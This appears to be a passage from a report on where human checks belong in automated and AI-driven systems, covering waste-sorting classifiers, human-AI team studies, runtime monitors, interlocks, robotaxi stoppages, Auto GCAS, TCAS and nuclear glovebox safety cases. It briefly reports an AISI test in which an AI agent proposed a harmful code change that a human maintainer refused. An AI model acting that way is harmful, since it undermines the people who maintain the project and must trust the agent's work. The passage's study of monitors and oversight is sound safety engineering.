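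Neither study tested Bainbridge's more serious long-term concern. She wrote that the operators of automated plants in her day had learned their skills by running plants by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. All the Polish and Norwegian doctors had performed at least 100 examinations before the studies began, so a site that hires an operator who has never handled radioactive waste can't assume the results apply.

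### Errors that look right

Attention and skill don't help if the operator cannot see anything wrong. Bainbridge pointed out that in process plants, an automatic controller can hide a growing fault by compensating for it. If a tank springs a slow leak, for example, the controller may open the inlet valve a little further each hour, and the level on the operator's screen stays constant until the valve can open no further. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems monitor for unusual adjustments of this kind and make their failures obvious.

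A classifier's errors can be just as hard to notice. Examples include the radiation meter labelled "plastic" and many of the cancers the breast-screening tool missed.

When people cannot judge a machine's answers well, giving them the final decision can make the results less accurate. In an experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 55% of the time, and an AI system was right 73% of the time. When people saw the system's answer and made the final decision, they were right 69% of the time. For every 100 reviews, they changed four more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

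The researchers also used the same interface in a task where people told bird species apart, with an AI system that was again right 73% of the time. This time people working alone scored 81%. People using the system scored 90%, so they must have corrected at least 17 of its 27 errors in every 100 pictures.

### People and AI together

Both results come from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It reports each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores). A *g* of 0.5 means that one average is half a standard deviation above the other.

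People with AI did better than people alone (average *g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the machine.

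Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the work for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. AI agents searched for the studies, read them and extracted the results. The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage.

| | 2024 analysis | October 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Combination compared with people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
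| Combination compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| 95% range for the second comparison | −0.39 to −0.07 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

The figures show that the problem has persisted with newer AI, but not that combinations have become worse, because the two ranges overlap. The 2026 comparison with the better of the person or the AI alone uses only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments did not test the AI by itself. The analysis also covers only peer-reviewed papers, which tend to lag behind the newest models.

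An average over so many different tasks can't predict the result for any particular one. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), an experiment on ordering stock, found the opposite of the average result. A conventional ordering program made a recommendation, a language model revised it, and a person made the final decision. These teams scored about 10% higher than the better of two simpler arrangements, which paired the program with either the person or the language model.

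The average results suggest that adding an operator could make sorting at the waste site worse. The invented classifier misplaces 2% of dangerous items and the operator misses 10%, and in the 2024 analysis, combinations in which the machine was better than the person usually did worse than the machine alone. But people made the final choice in more than 95% of those cases and could replace a right answer with a wrong one. The waste operator could not do that if limited to the tray for doubtful items. The experiments also mostly measured average performance on tasks where errors were common, whereas the concern at the waste site is two dangerous errors among 10,000 placements.

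### When reviewers catch the error

People catch machines' mistakes in some settings. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), an AI agent proposed a harmful code change to a public software project and a human maintainer refused it, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). One refusal is weak evidence of how often maintainers succeed, and AISI judged that the margin was narrow in several cases because it depended on human vigilance.

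A maintainer's task differs from a safety driver's in ways that probably help. The maintainer knows the project well and decides on each proposed change separately, and a change takes effect only if someone approves it. In the bird experiment, too, people judged one picture at a time and were good at the task. The students who flew without an aid caught 97% of the events that their classmates' aid failed to announce, so those events were easy to see for anyone looking.

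These cases suggest that people can check a machine's work effectively if they know the subject and have to make an active judgement. Most remedies for missed errors are meant to create those conditions.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

If the waste operator had to choose a category before the classifier's label appeared, they could not simply accept the label. In the invented example, this would reduce *t* to zero and cut the errors that get through from 1.03 to 0.79 a year. At ten seconds an item, choosing first would take about 28 hours a year, which is little time by the standards of a nuclear site.

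The evidence for this remedy is encouraging but indirect. Students without the aid missed far fewer of the critical events, and breast-screening readers without computer marks missed fewer of the cancers that the computer had not marked. But those people never saw the machine's answer. Someone who judges first and then sees a different answer may still abandon a correct judgement. The site could prevent this by sending every item on which the operator and the machine disagree to the tray for doubtful items, without asking the operator to reconsider. Someone would then have to deal with some harmless items that the operator had misjudged.

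Judging everything twice can also overload people. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which operators performed worse with a computer's help, because they still made the decisions and also had to check the computer. A bored operator could also click "plastic" for every item without looking, just as a plant operator can fill in a log without reading the gauges.

### Planted errors

Airports, factories or waste sites could keep checkers alert by planting known errors. If the waste site planted one mislabelled dummy battery a week, the operator would meet a dangerous error about once in 200 placements instead of once in 5,000. The site could also estimate how often the operator misses such errors. If the operator missed 25 of 50 planted errors in a year, the 95% range for the miss rate would be about 36% to 64%.

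Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to make a computer fail more often on purpose, because operators would stop trusting it. This objection is weaker if operators know that the site plants errors and learn after each one that it was a test, because they can then tell the classifier's own errors from the planted ones.

However, frequent errors alone do not keep people alert. In the student experiment, the aid made a mistake every five or six minutes on average, and the students still missed 41% of the events that it failed to announce. Immediate feedback might make planted errors more effective, but that experiment did not test it. The dummies also have to resemble the classifier's real errors, or the operator may learn only to spot unusually clean batteries.

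### Instructions, reminders and a second person

Skitka's report also describes a test of cheaper remedies, with 144 students. Half of the crews consisted of one student and half of two. Some crews saw the word "Verify" beside every recommendation, and each crew received one of three kinds of training. The training was the only measure that reduced the number of times students followed wrong advice:

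| Training | Wrong advice followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Told that they could check the aid's advice | 3.84 |
| Told that they must check it | 3.31 |
| Taught about the errors people make with such aids | 2.59 |

The lesson about typical errors worked better than an order to check, but students who had the lesson still followed 43% of the wrong advice. None of the measures reduced the number of events that students missed when the aid was silent, probably because silence, unlike wrong advice, gives a person nothing to check.

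The second person made no measurable difference to either kind of error. That person also had to solve multiplication problems, which simulated a co-pilot's other duties, so the result may not apply to a colleague whose only job is checking. The finding still counts against any safety case that gives full credit for a second reviewer.

Telling people they would have to answer for their decisions did not clearly help them notice the machine's mistakes. Mosier and colleagues tried this with professional pilots and found no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

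### Practice without the machine

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift to maintain their skills. Where that is unsafe or impractical, they can practise on a simulator. A simple simulator can teach how the plant generally behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training also has to cover general problem-solving. Bainbridge added that operators of the most successful automated systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice in normal work.

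Some operators want to practice controlling the process themselves. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift to stop the operators from switching to manual.

The Polish results cast doubt on this remedy. In the months after the AI tool arrived, the endoscopists did nearly half of their examinations (648 of 1,382) without it, but their detection rate in those examinations still fell. If the tool caused the fall, regular practice without the tool was not enough to prevent it.

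Practice may help someone more if they are still learning. If the waste operator sorted ten items a day by remote control, without seeing any labels, they would handle about 2,500 items a year, including about 25 dangerous ones, while an operator who only watched for the classifier's dangerous errors would see two a year.

### Displays of uncertainty

Many designers try to direct people's attention by showing how confident the machine is. In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither confidence scores nor explanations significantly affected how well people and AI performed together. In 2026, they found that people improved more with AI when it gave explanations. They treat this as a hypothesis for further experiments, because the studies with explanations may have differed from the others in other ways.

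A confidence display can help only with errors the machine makes with low confidence, and it may make the others harder to catch. Suppose the invented classifier flags its 500 least certain placements a year, and these include, on average, 1.2 of the two dangerous errors. The operator judges every flagged item with full attention and misses 32.5% of those errors, so 0.39 a year get through. If the operator treats the unflagged items as before, another 0.41 get through, for a total of 0.8 a year, compared with 1.03 without the display.

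But the operator may assume an item is safe because it has no flag, as some breast-screening readers seem to have done with unmarked X-rays. If the chance of accepting an unflagged label without judging the item rises from 20% to 60%, about 0.61 of the unflagged errors get through and the total is back to 1.0, so the display brings almost no benefit. The radiation meter would probably be unflagged, because a classifier that was not trained on such meters can be very confident that one is a piece of plastic.

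## Barriers and automatic safeguards as alternatives to a person

Premise 6 in the argument for a human check is that no other practicable safeguard does as well without a person. A physical barrier, such as a steel plate between two drums, doesn't need the second cameras, planted errors and regular practice that can make an operator more reliable. To test the premise, engineers have to compare the operator with the other ways of reducing the same risk, and safety engineering has a customary order for considering them.

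### The order of preference

Engineers first try to remove the hazard. If they can't, they keep it from reaching anyone, and then add automatic protection. They rely on people and procedures only for the risk that remains. The US military's safety standard gives a more detailed order, with warning devices fourth and signs, procedures and training last. The Global Mining Guidelines Group's *System Safety for Autonomous Mining*, a white paper from a network of mining companies and their suppliers, recommends starting this work at the earliest concept stage, when removing a hazard may only mean changing a drawing.

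The table applies the order to the invented waste cell, considering each measure by itself.

| Step | Measure | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | The site stops accepting most battery-powered equipment, so 10 dangerous items arrive each year instead of 100 | Misplacements fall from 2 to 0.2 a year |
| Contain | Walls between the drums keep any fire to one drum | Misplacements stay at 2, but their average cost falls from about £56,000 to £7,000 a year |
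| Protect automatically | A sensor keeps a drum's hatch shut when it detects a battery, and misses 1% | Misplacements fall to 0.02 a year |
| Rely on people | An operator approves each placement | Misplacements fall to 0.65 a year |

Human action ranks below barriers and automatic safeguards because more has to go right each time. A wall holds back a fire even if nobody has noticed it. An automatic safeguard needs a working sensor, a correct rule and a working motor. A person has to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act, and may do this worse at 3 a.m. or after months without an error. Procedures also become less reliable over time because each new employee has to learn them. British nuclear designers apply the same ranking when they plan for about 30 minutes without operator action.

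Engineers can use the order to decide what to consider first, but it doesn't guarantee that an automatic safeguard will work better than a person. Automatic stall protection caused the dive on Qantas Flight 72. A measure near the top of the list can also depend on a human check that is easy to overlook. If the sites that send the waste keep batteries out by having staff remove them by hand, people are still doing the checking, but at a different site.

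### Walls, interlocks and monitors

A physical barrier is the easiest of these safeguards to analyse, because an engineer can calculate the maximum force of a robot's impact and build the barrier to withstand it. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use*, a white paper from the RAIN research hub, recommends that when a site gives a robot autonomy, it should at first keep the existing barriers around the robot as a last defence if the other safety systems fail.

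But a robot can get stuck against a wall, and then someone may have to go in and free it. The white paper therefore suggests adding a logical barrier, which is software that tracks the robot's position and stops it in a buffer zone before it reaches the wall. The buffer must be at least

*v* × *r* + *v*² / (2 × *b*)

wide, where *v* is the robot's top speed, *r* is the time the software takes to react, and *b* is how quickly the brakes reduce the speed. For an arm that moves at 1 metre per second, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and braking of 2 metres per second each second, the buffer is 35 centimetres. At twice the speed it is 1.2 metres, so an engineer who tested the barrier at a gentle pace could make it far too narrow.

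An interlock blocks an action until its measurements meet a set condition. A microwave oven, for example, will not run with its door open. An interlock can fail by permitting a dangerous action or by blocking a necessary one, as it did on the A320 at Warsaw, where an interlock meant to prevent reverse thrust in flight withheld it on the runway.

A runtime monitor watches a more complex component and steps in when necessary. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a common arrangement with three parts. A primary controller, which may be a person, an ordinary program or a neural network, issues commands. A monitor lets the safe commands through and replaces unsafe ones with commands from the third part, a simple backup controller. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 works on a similar principle. It has a complex main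 controller and a second one, based on the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the limits of the simpler design.

The monitor has to act before a limit is broken. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall and heading towards it at 100 miles an hour has not crashed yet, but it can no longer brake in time. The monitor therefore has to check that the backup manoeuvre would still work from the car's next position. For the robot arm, this means braking as soon as the distance to the wall falls to the width of the buffer.

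Some newer monitors take over gradually. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe one that mixes the pilot's command with the backup command:

(1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × backup command

*λ* is zero when the aircraft is far from any limit, and the pilot flies normally. It rises towards one as the aircraft nears the edge of the region from which the backup manoeuvre can still recover it. The researchers tested the monitor on a modified F-16 in 14 scenarios over five flights, and it kept the aircraft within its limits on altitude, g-force and position even when the pilot tried to break them. Fourteen successes alone are compatible with a failure rate of up to 19% per scenario. The mathematical proof behind the design is stronger evidence, but it depends on how well the researchers' equations describe the aircraft.

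### A governor for the classifier

The RAIN white paper applies this idea to machine learning. It recommends that designers never connect a learned classifier directly to machinery, and instead put a "governor" between them to check each output. The governor should be simple enough for engineers to analyse fully.

In the waste cell, the governor could be a short program that controls the drum hatches and reads a metal sensor. Suppose nothing in the combustible drum should contain metal. When the classifier labels an item "combustible", the governor checks the sensor. If the sensor detects no metal, the governor opens the hatch. If it detects metal, the governor sends the item to the tray for doubtful items. If the sensor gives no reading, perhaps because a cable has come loose, the hatch stays shut and the governor alerts the operator. The white paper suggests running such a monitor on separate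 hardware, so that one computer fault can't disable both the classifier and its check.

With this design, engineers don't need to verify the governor again when the supplier retrains the classifier, even though the site can no longer rely on its old test results. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verifying the governor also gets no harder as the primary controller grows more complex. Retraining can still change the risk. If it raised the classifier's error rate from 2% to 10%, the number of dangerous errors reaching the governor would rise from two to ten a year, and five times as many would get past it.

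### What a proof covers

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program has a stated property in every case, whereas testing checks only a sample of cases. A model checker, one common tool, examines every state that a description of the system allows. If the governor handles six labels, three sensor results, two hatch positions and two arm positions, it has 72 combinations. A computer can check all of them, and every sequence of steps between them, in a moment, but it could not check every picture a camera might take.

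Such a proof could establish that the combustible drum's hatch opens only when the sensor reports no metal, but not that batteries never enter the drum. If the sensor misses a small battery, the governor will open the hatch without breaking its rule.

Fisher, Dennis and Luckcuck (2022) make a similar distinction in *Can we use autonomous robotic systems in hazardous environments?* They regard strong verification as essential for a system's high-level choices, but accept that it might not be possible for tasks such as image classification. For those tasks, they ask for other evidence, such as the worst-case rate of wrong labels and tests of whether small changes to a picture change its label.

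Many monitors treat their measurements as exact. *Predictive Zonotope Reduction* (2026) warns that most tools in one widely used family do not explicitly account for sensor uncertainty, so their verdicts may seem more certain than they are. Suppose the waste site's rule allows up to 10 grams of metal, and the sensor is accurate to within 3 grams. A reading of 8 grams could come from an item with 11. Lowering the threshold to 7 grams would prevent this error, but the governor would then reject more harmless items. Cameras make the problem harder. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) explains that a monitor that receives only images has to infer distances and speeds from pixels, so even a precise rule about distance depends on an estimate.

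A proof also covers only the system that the engineers described. If their description leaves out the possibility that a hatch sticks open, the guarantee does not cover that failure. Proving that a system follows a rule also does not show that the rule is a good one. Engineers could have proved that the A320's software followed its rule for detecting the ground, and the aircraft would still have overrun the runway at Warsaw.

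### Adding an interlock to the waste cell

Suppose the governor and its sensor miss 1% of misplaced dangerous items. Without an operator, they let through 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 errors a year. The operator alone, who misses 32.5% of the classifier's errors, lets through 2 × 0.325 = 0.65 a year. If the operator's misses are unrelated to those of the governor and sensor, using both lets through 2 × 0.325 × 0.01 = 0.0065 a year.

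| Safeguards after the classifier | Dangerous errors a year | Compared with the limit of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 200 times the limit |
| Operator | 0.65 | 65 times the limit |
| Interlock | 0.02 | Twice the limit |
| Operator and interlock | 0.0065 | Within the limit |

If the interlock and the operator are compared directly, premise 6 is false, because the interlock performs more than 30 times as well. But the interlock alone does not meet the target, and adding the operator brings the total below it. A fairer test of the premise is whether any practicable set of safeguards would meet the target without a person.

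Adding an operator may also fail to bring the total within the limit. To do so, the operator has to catch at least half of the errors that the interlock misses. If the interlock misses only tiny batteries inside plastic meters, which the operator can't recognise either, the total stays at 0.02. Even if the operator's misses are unrelated to the interlock's, the figure of 32.5% applies only if the operator judges every item. With the lapses of attention and misplaced trust in the earlier example, the operator misses about 51%, and the total is 0.0103, just over the limit.

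A second sensor might replace the operator. A scale that missed 30% of the remaining errors would bring the total down to 0.006, if its misses were unrelated to those of the metal sensor. The misses would probably be related, since a very small battery is both light and low in metal, and both sensors could miss it. An X-ray scanner might fail on different items.

The site could instead improve the interlock until it missed only 0.5%, which would meet the limit without an operator. To show this with the 3/n bound, the interlock would have to catch 600 misplaced dummies without a miss. An operator would have to catch just as many, but operators can try harder when they know they are being tested and lose interest when errors become rare, which a sensor doesn't do. The dummies would still have to resemble the items that the classifier gets wrong.

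False alarms may bring people back into the process. If the interlock rejects 2% of the 9,900 harmless items, 198 a year go into the tray for doubtful items, and somebody has to sort them. But that person has a much easier job than the original operator, because a rejected item is a clear signal to look closely.

### When stopping is the wrong response

A monitor needs a safe state to put the machine in. For a factory robot, this is often a standstill. An aeroplane can't stop in the air, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest a circling path instead. For a spacecraft, they suggest a safe orbit. In the waste cell, stopping with a damaged battery in the gripper could be worse than carrying on. It might be safer to put the battery in a steel box of sand within the arm's reach, with enough stored power to move it there.

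The robotaxis that blocked San Francisco's streets in 2022 stopped where no vehicle should. Thieme and colleagues suggested that the robotaxis might have caused less disruption if they could have reached a parking space first. Larger fleets have since had the same problem.

During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but some waited for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. Fortune (2025) reports that some stopped in the middle of junctions, forcing other drivers to swerve around them. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, which summarises a Fast Company review of city documents, reports nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or more. One car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and another delayed firefighters on their way to the burning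 substation that had caused the power cut. Workers had to move about 60 cars by hand. Some of the stopped cars blocked one another. Stanford CIS, a law school research centre, pointed out that such a jam is hard to clear if the company treats each car separately.

In this case, a human check was part of the cause. Waymo had required confirmation as a precaution when its fleet was small. The company responded by giving the cars information about power cuts so they could proceed more decisively, which in effect makes them rely less on a person.

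More than 100 robotaxis run by Baidu stopped in Wuhan one evening in spring 2026. Police blamed a "system malfunction", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Nobody was reported hurt, but some passengers were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. On 4 July 2026, crowds and closed roads trapped about a dozen Waymo cars in San Francisco's holiday traffic for so long that some ran out of battery power, according to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*. A car with a flat battery can't leave its safe state even after the road clears.

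One stopped robotaxi is usually just a nuisance, but Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the possibility of hundreds stopped during an earthquake, flood or fire. A fleet's safety case therefore has to cover every car entering its safe state at the same time.

### An F-16 that pulls up by itself

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. A recorded cockpit warning gave the altitude, then the instruction to pull up. The student's instructor, in another aircraft, radioed three orders to recover. These warnings all failed because they needed a conscious pilot. Around the instructor's third call, the aircraft rolled its wings level and pulled up automatically, recovering less than 3,000 feet above the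 ground.

Hobbs and colleagues use this flight to introduce the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which entered service in 2014. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system compares the aircraft's position and performance with a stored map of the terrain. If it predicts a crash, at the last moment it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It does this without the pilot's permission, although the pilot can override it.

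Hobbs and Li explain that Auto GCAS acts only after a pilot would have reacted, so an alert pilot on a low-level mission should rarely notice it. This delay keeps the system and the pilot from competing for control. The U.S. Air Force also required that the system activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision. Auto GCAS contains no machine learning.

Lockheed Martin, which helped to develop the system, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The head of the company's Israeli arm gave the same totals in December 2026 when announcing that Israel would fit the system to its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Some of those pilots might have recovered without help, though the unconscious student almost certainly could not have recovered in time. The US Air Force Research Laboratory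 also helped to develop the system, and its *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that 75% of F-16 deaths occur when a pilot flies a controllable aircraft into the ground, and that the system can prevent 98% of these. That would be nearly three-quarters of all F-16 deaths. However, the 98% is the developers' estimate, and checking it would require a count of the crashes the system failed to prevent as well as the saves.

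### Two instructions over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, the collision-avoidance system used on airliners. Singletary and colleagues note that such systems warn the pilots and recommend a manoeuvre, which the pilots then fly. The units in the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew climbs while the other descends.

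An air traffic controller in Zurich, working alone at two stations, noticed the conflict late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, the traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS) on their aircraft issued a command to climb, and the one on the 757 issued a command to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the 757's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

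Each instruction was reasonable given the information behind it. The controller could not see what TCAS had advised, and the two TCAS units could not account for the controller's instruction. If both crews had followed TCAS, one aircraft would have climbed away from the other. The rules at the time did not make clear enough which instruction took priority. In 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air travel, clarified that pilots should follow TCAS even when a controller says otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

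In this accident, a human safeguard defeated an automatic one. The new rule gave the machine priority over the person on the ground, who had less up-to-date information and no time to find out what each crew was doing. A pilot still moves the controls, so the rule did not remove people from the decision entirely.

### Narrow tasks and open-ended decisions

Auto GCAS and TCAS each have one narrow task, a clear trigger and very little time to act. Both rely on quantities that instruments can measure, such as height above the ground or distance to another aircraft. Both have an escape manoeuvre that is nearly always safer than carrying on.

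Automatic control can also work under somewhat looser conditions. In December 2025, a private plane in Colorado lost cabin pressure, and its emergency system, Garmin's Autoland, flew it to an airport, radioed the control tower and landed. SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'* calls this the system's first real-world use. Autoland had much more to do than the system that pulls up an F-16, but it had minutes to do it. Its trigger is also less certain, since a pilot who stops touching the controls may be unconscious or just busy. The plane's owner said the two pilots had put on oxygen masks and were ready to take over if the system malfunctioned.

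This kind of safeguard can also be used with AI. For example, a monitor can check the altitude of an aircraft flown by a neural network without any information about how the network computes its commands. The safeguard is difficult to apply to open-ended decisions, where nothing a simple instrument can measure reveals the harm.

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to tidy its files. A monitor can stop the agent from deleting anything outside one folder or spending more than £100, and engineers could prove that those rules hold. But they could not write a similar rule to determine whether an old contract will matter in a lawsuit next year. A monitor that could predict this would need to model the business about as well as the agent does, which would make it too complex to verify. The monitor also has no default action that is always safe. Keeping every file preserves the contract but may break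 a legal duty to delete a customer's data.

Such decisions often lack the time pressure that justified giving the machine priority in an aircraft. The contract can usually wait until someone from the legal department has read it. Automatic rules, such as requiring backups, can limit the damage an agent does, but within those limits premise 6 is much more plausible than it is for an aircraft seconds from hitting the ground.

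## Choosing which decisions a person keeps

Engineers can turn the six premises into a procedure for deciding where a person belongs, one decision at a time.

1. List the machine's decisions, including any decision to wait.
2. Grade the harm each decision could cause, and note whether anyone could undo it.
3. Compare the time available for a person to act with the time they would need.
4. Estimate how many of the machine's errors the person would miss.
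5. Compare the person with other safeguards, separately and in combination.
6. Assign the decision to human approval, to human monitoring, or to the machine alone.
7. Check the assumptions once the machine is in operation.

The steps that take the least work come early. A team might grade the harms and compare the times in a few days, which would settle many decisions before anyone had to run thousands of dummies to measure a miss rate.

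Human approval suits a decision that could do serious, irreversible harm and can wait. Monitoring by a person suits a decision that can't wait for approval each time, if errors give a clear signal and leave time to intervene. The machine can decide alone if the harm is slight or easy to undo. It must also decide alone if nobody could react in time, but then it needs an automatic safeguard. Sometimes no arrangement brings the risk within the limit, and the site operator has to change the task or give it up.

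Assigning a person also adds to the list, because the analysts must then consider that person's wrong refusals too.

### Fitts's lists

An older approach compares the abilities of people and machines. In 1951, the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues listed what each did better in a report on American air traffic control. They thought people were better at noticing faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts, generalising from particular cases, and exercising judgement. Machines, in their view, were better at reacting quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, calculating, and doing many things at once. Designers have used such lists ever since to give each task to whichever is better at it.

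Parts of the 1951 lists are out of date, since software now recognises many patterns better than people do. A designer could update them. In the invented waste cell, the classifier misplaces 2% of dangerous items and a person misses 10%, so a designer following an updated list would let the classifier choose the drum. But we can't tell from these error rates whether 2% is good enough, or whether the classifier and a person would do better together.

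The main objection to such lists is that they assume a designer can move a task between people and machines and leave the rest of the work unchanged. Sidney Dekker and David Woods, who study human factors in safety, argued in 2002 that automation changes what people do and creates new ways for them to fail. Someone who is very good at recognising batteries when sorting waste by hand may be much worse at it after a year of approving a classifier's labels, so their score at hand sorting is a poor guide to how well they will check the classifier's work.

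The lists are still useful for a first guess. Nobody needs a long analysis to conclude that a person shouldn't fire an airbag.

### The waste cell's decisions

The table applies the first six steps to five of the robot's decisions.

| Decision | Possible harm | Time for a person to act | Assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which item to lift next | A short delay, easily made up | No limit | Robot alone |
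| How tightly to grip an item | A crushed battery catches fire | Less than a second | Robot alone, with a limit on its force |
| Which drum to use | A fire that may spread | The robot can wait | Human approval, with the interlock |
| Whether to drop a smoking battery into the box of sand | A fire on the sorting table | A few seconds | Robot alone, which then alerts the operator |
| Whether a full drum is getting too warm | A fire in the drum | Six hours, of which the response takes three and a half | Human monitoring, with an alarm |

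The choice of drum needs the most work. The metal-sensing interlock misses 1% of the dangerous errors, so on its own it lets through 0.02 a year, twice the limit. The operator has to stop at least half of these, and whether they can depends on what they see and when they see it.

Suppose the operator checks every item with the classifier's label on the screen, and seeing the label raises their miss rate from 32.5% to 60%. Then 2 × 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.012 errors a year get through, and the site misses its target even with two safeguards.

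The site could instead show the operator only the items that the classifier marks as doubtful. This saves time and gives the operator a reason to look closely. Suppose the classifier flags 70% of its dangerous errors, or 1.4 a year, and the operator misses 32.5% of those. About 0.46 flagged errors a year then reach the interlock, along with the 0.6 that the classifier did not flag. The interlock lets through 1% of the total, or 0.0106 a year, which is just over the limit. The classifier would have to flag at least 74% of its errors to meet the limit. Even then, the operator would never see a radiation meter that the classifier confidently labels "plastic".

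If the operator judges every item before the label appears, their miss rate returns to 32.5% and the total to 0.0065.

| Operator's task | Classifier's errors that the operator misses | Errors a year that also get past the interlock |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.02 |
| Check every item with the label showing | 60% | 0.012 |
| Judge only the doubtful items | 53% | 0.0106 |
| Judge every item before seeing the label | 32.5% | 0.0065 |

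This last arrangement stays within the 0.01 limit even if the operator's attention lapses on one item in ten, which raises their miss rate to about 39% and the total to 0.0079. It is less tolerant of batteries too small for either the interlock or the operator to catch. If these make up more than about a quarter of the interlock's misses, the total exceeds 0.01 again.

### Whether the operator is worth the cost

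The operator spends 28 hours a year judging items, which costs roughly £1,400 at an invented rate of £50 an hour. In the earlier event tree, a misplaced battery costs about £28,000 on average. The operator prevents 0.0135 misplacements a year, which saves about £380, so the check costs nearly four times as much as it saves.

John Locke suggested factors of three for workers and around ten for higher risks to the public. With those factors, ALARP might require such a check only to protect the public. But the site also has to meet its tolerable rate, and the interlock alone does not achieve that. If the managers cannot find a better safeguard, they need the operator regardless of the ratio.

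If the interlock had a better sensor that missed only 0.5% of errors, it would meet the limit by itself. The operator would then save about £190 a year for the same £1,400, so the cost would be more than seven times the saving. Once the managers had shown that the sensor was that good, they could reasonably leave the choice of drum to the robot and the interlock, unless a fire would mainly endanger people outside the site.

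Whichever arrangement the engineers choose, its figures can change in operation. With the operator judging first, the classifier's error rate can rise from 2% to about 3.1% before the site exceeds its limit. The engineers could not detect such a rise from ordinary waste, because two errors in one year and three in the next could easily be chance. If they ran 2,000 realistic dummies through the classifier each year, they would expect about 40 errors at the old rate and 62 at the higher one, a large enough difference to notice. They would also have to keep testing the sensor and planting errors for the operator to find.

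### A safety case for a robotic glovebox

Engineers in the British nuclear industry have worked through parts of this procedure for more realistic machines. One is a glovebox, a sealed cabinet in which workers normally handle radioactive material through built-in gloves. *Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics* (Mulvana, Marsland and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case for a version in which two robot arms would identify, cut, clean and package samples. The cabinet and arms exist, but the AI that would direct them is hypothetical, so the team could analyse its decisions without putting anyone at risk.

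The team used the decision analysis in SACE, the University of York's safety guidance, and rated each outcome by severity to separate those that could hurt someone from those that were only inconvenient.

The robot can meet two of the team's requirements without a person watching the arm. In one scenario, an arm carries an object towards its support frame and does not stop. The collision could break the glovebox's seal, so the team required the arm to keep a safe distance from the frame. In another, an arm grips a radioactive object with the wrong tool and may spread contamination, so the team required the robot to make sure it has the right tool before it grips anything.

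Mulvana and colleagues also found that a fixed, pre-programmed action could replace a significant number of the robot's decisions and work just as well. This option is worth considering in the first step of the procedure, before comparing a person with a machine. The waste robot, for example, could always lift the item nearest its gripper, so nobody would have to analyse how it chooses.

The analysis was a lot of work even for one cabinet, and the team had to limit it to four tasks, such as grasping an object and preparing to cut a sample. They expected the extra safety case for the AI to roughly double the time spent on safety assurance at first. They excluded passing items out of the glovebox, which they knew to be hazardous but considered beyond current technology.

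The paper is better evidence that engineers can start such an analysis than that the analysis makes a robot safe. The project was about 40% complete, and SACE gave the team no method for checking that they had considered every relevant condition, so they relied on review by colleagues. A glovebox is also an easy case, because its operators control the light, pressure and humidity inside. Two of the six authors came from the York programme that developed SACE, but the paper does list several of SACE's shortcomings.

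### Trials with the nuclear regulators

ONR has twice used a regulatory sandbox, an arrangement in which companies and regulators work through a proposed technology before anyone applies to use it. The first trial had two examples, a robotic glovebox and AI that helps inspectors find defects in a plant's structures. ONR describes the trial in *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector*, written with the Environment Agency, which regulates radioactive waste and discharges in England.

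The participants did not think anyone could yet put a reliability figure on an AI component. They recommended that the safety case assume a failure probability of one for any AI component whose failure could have significant consequences.

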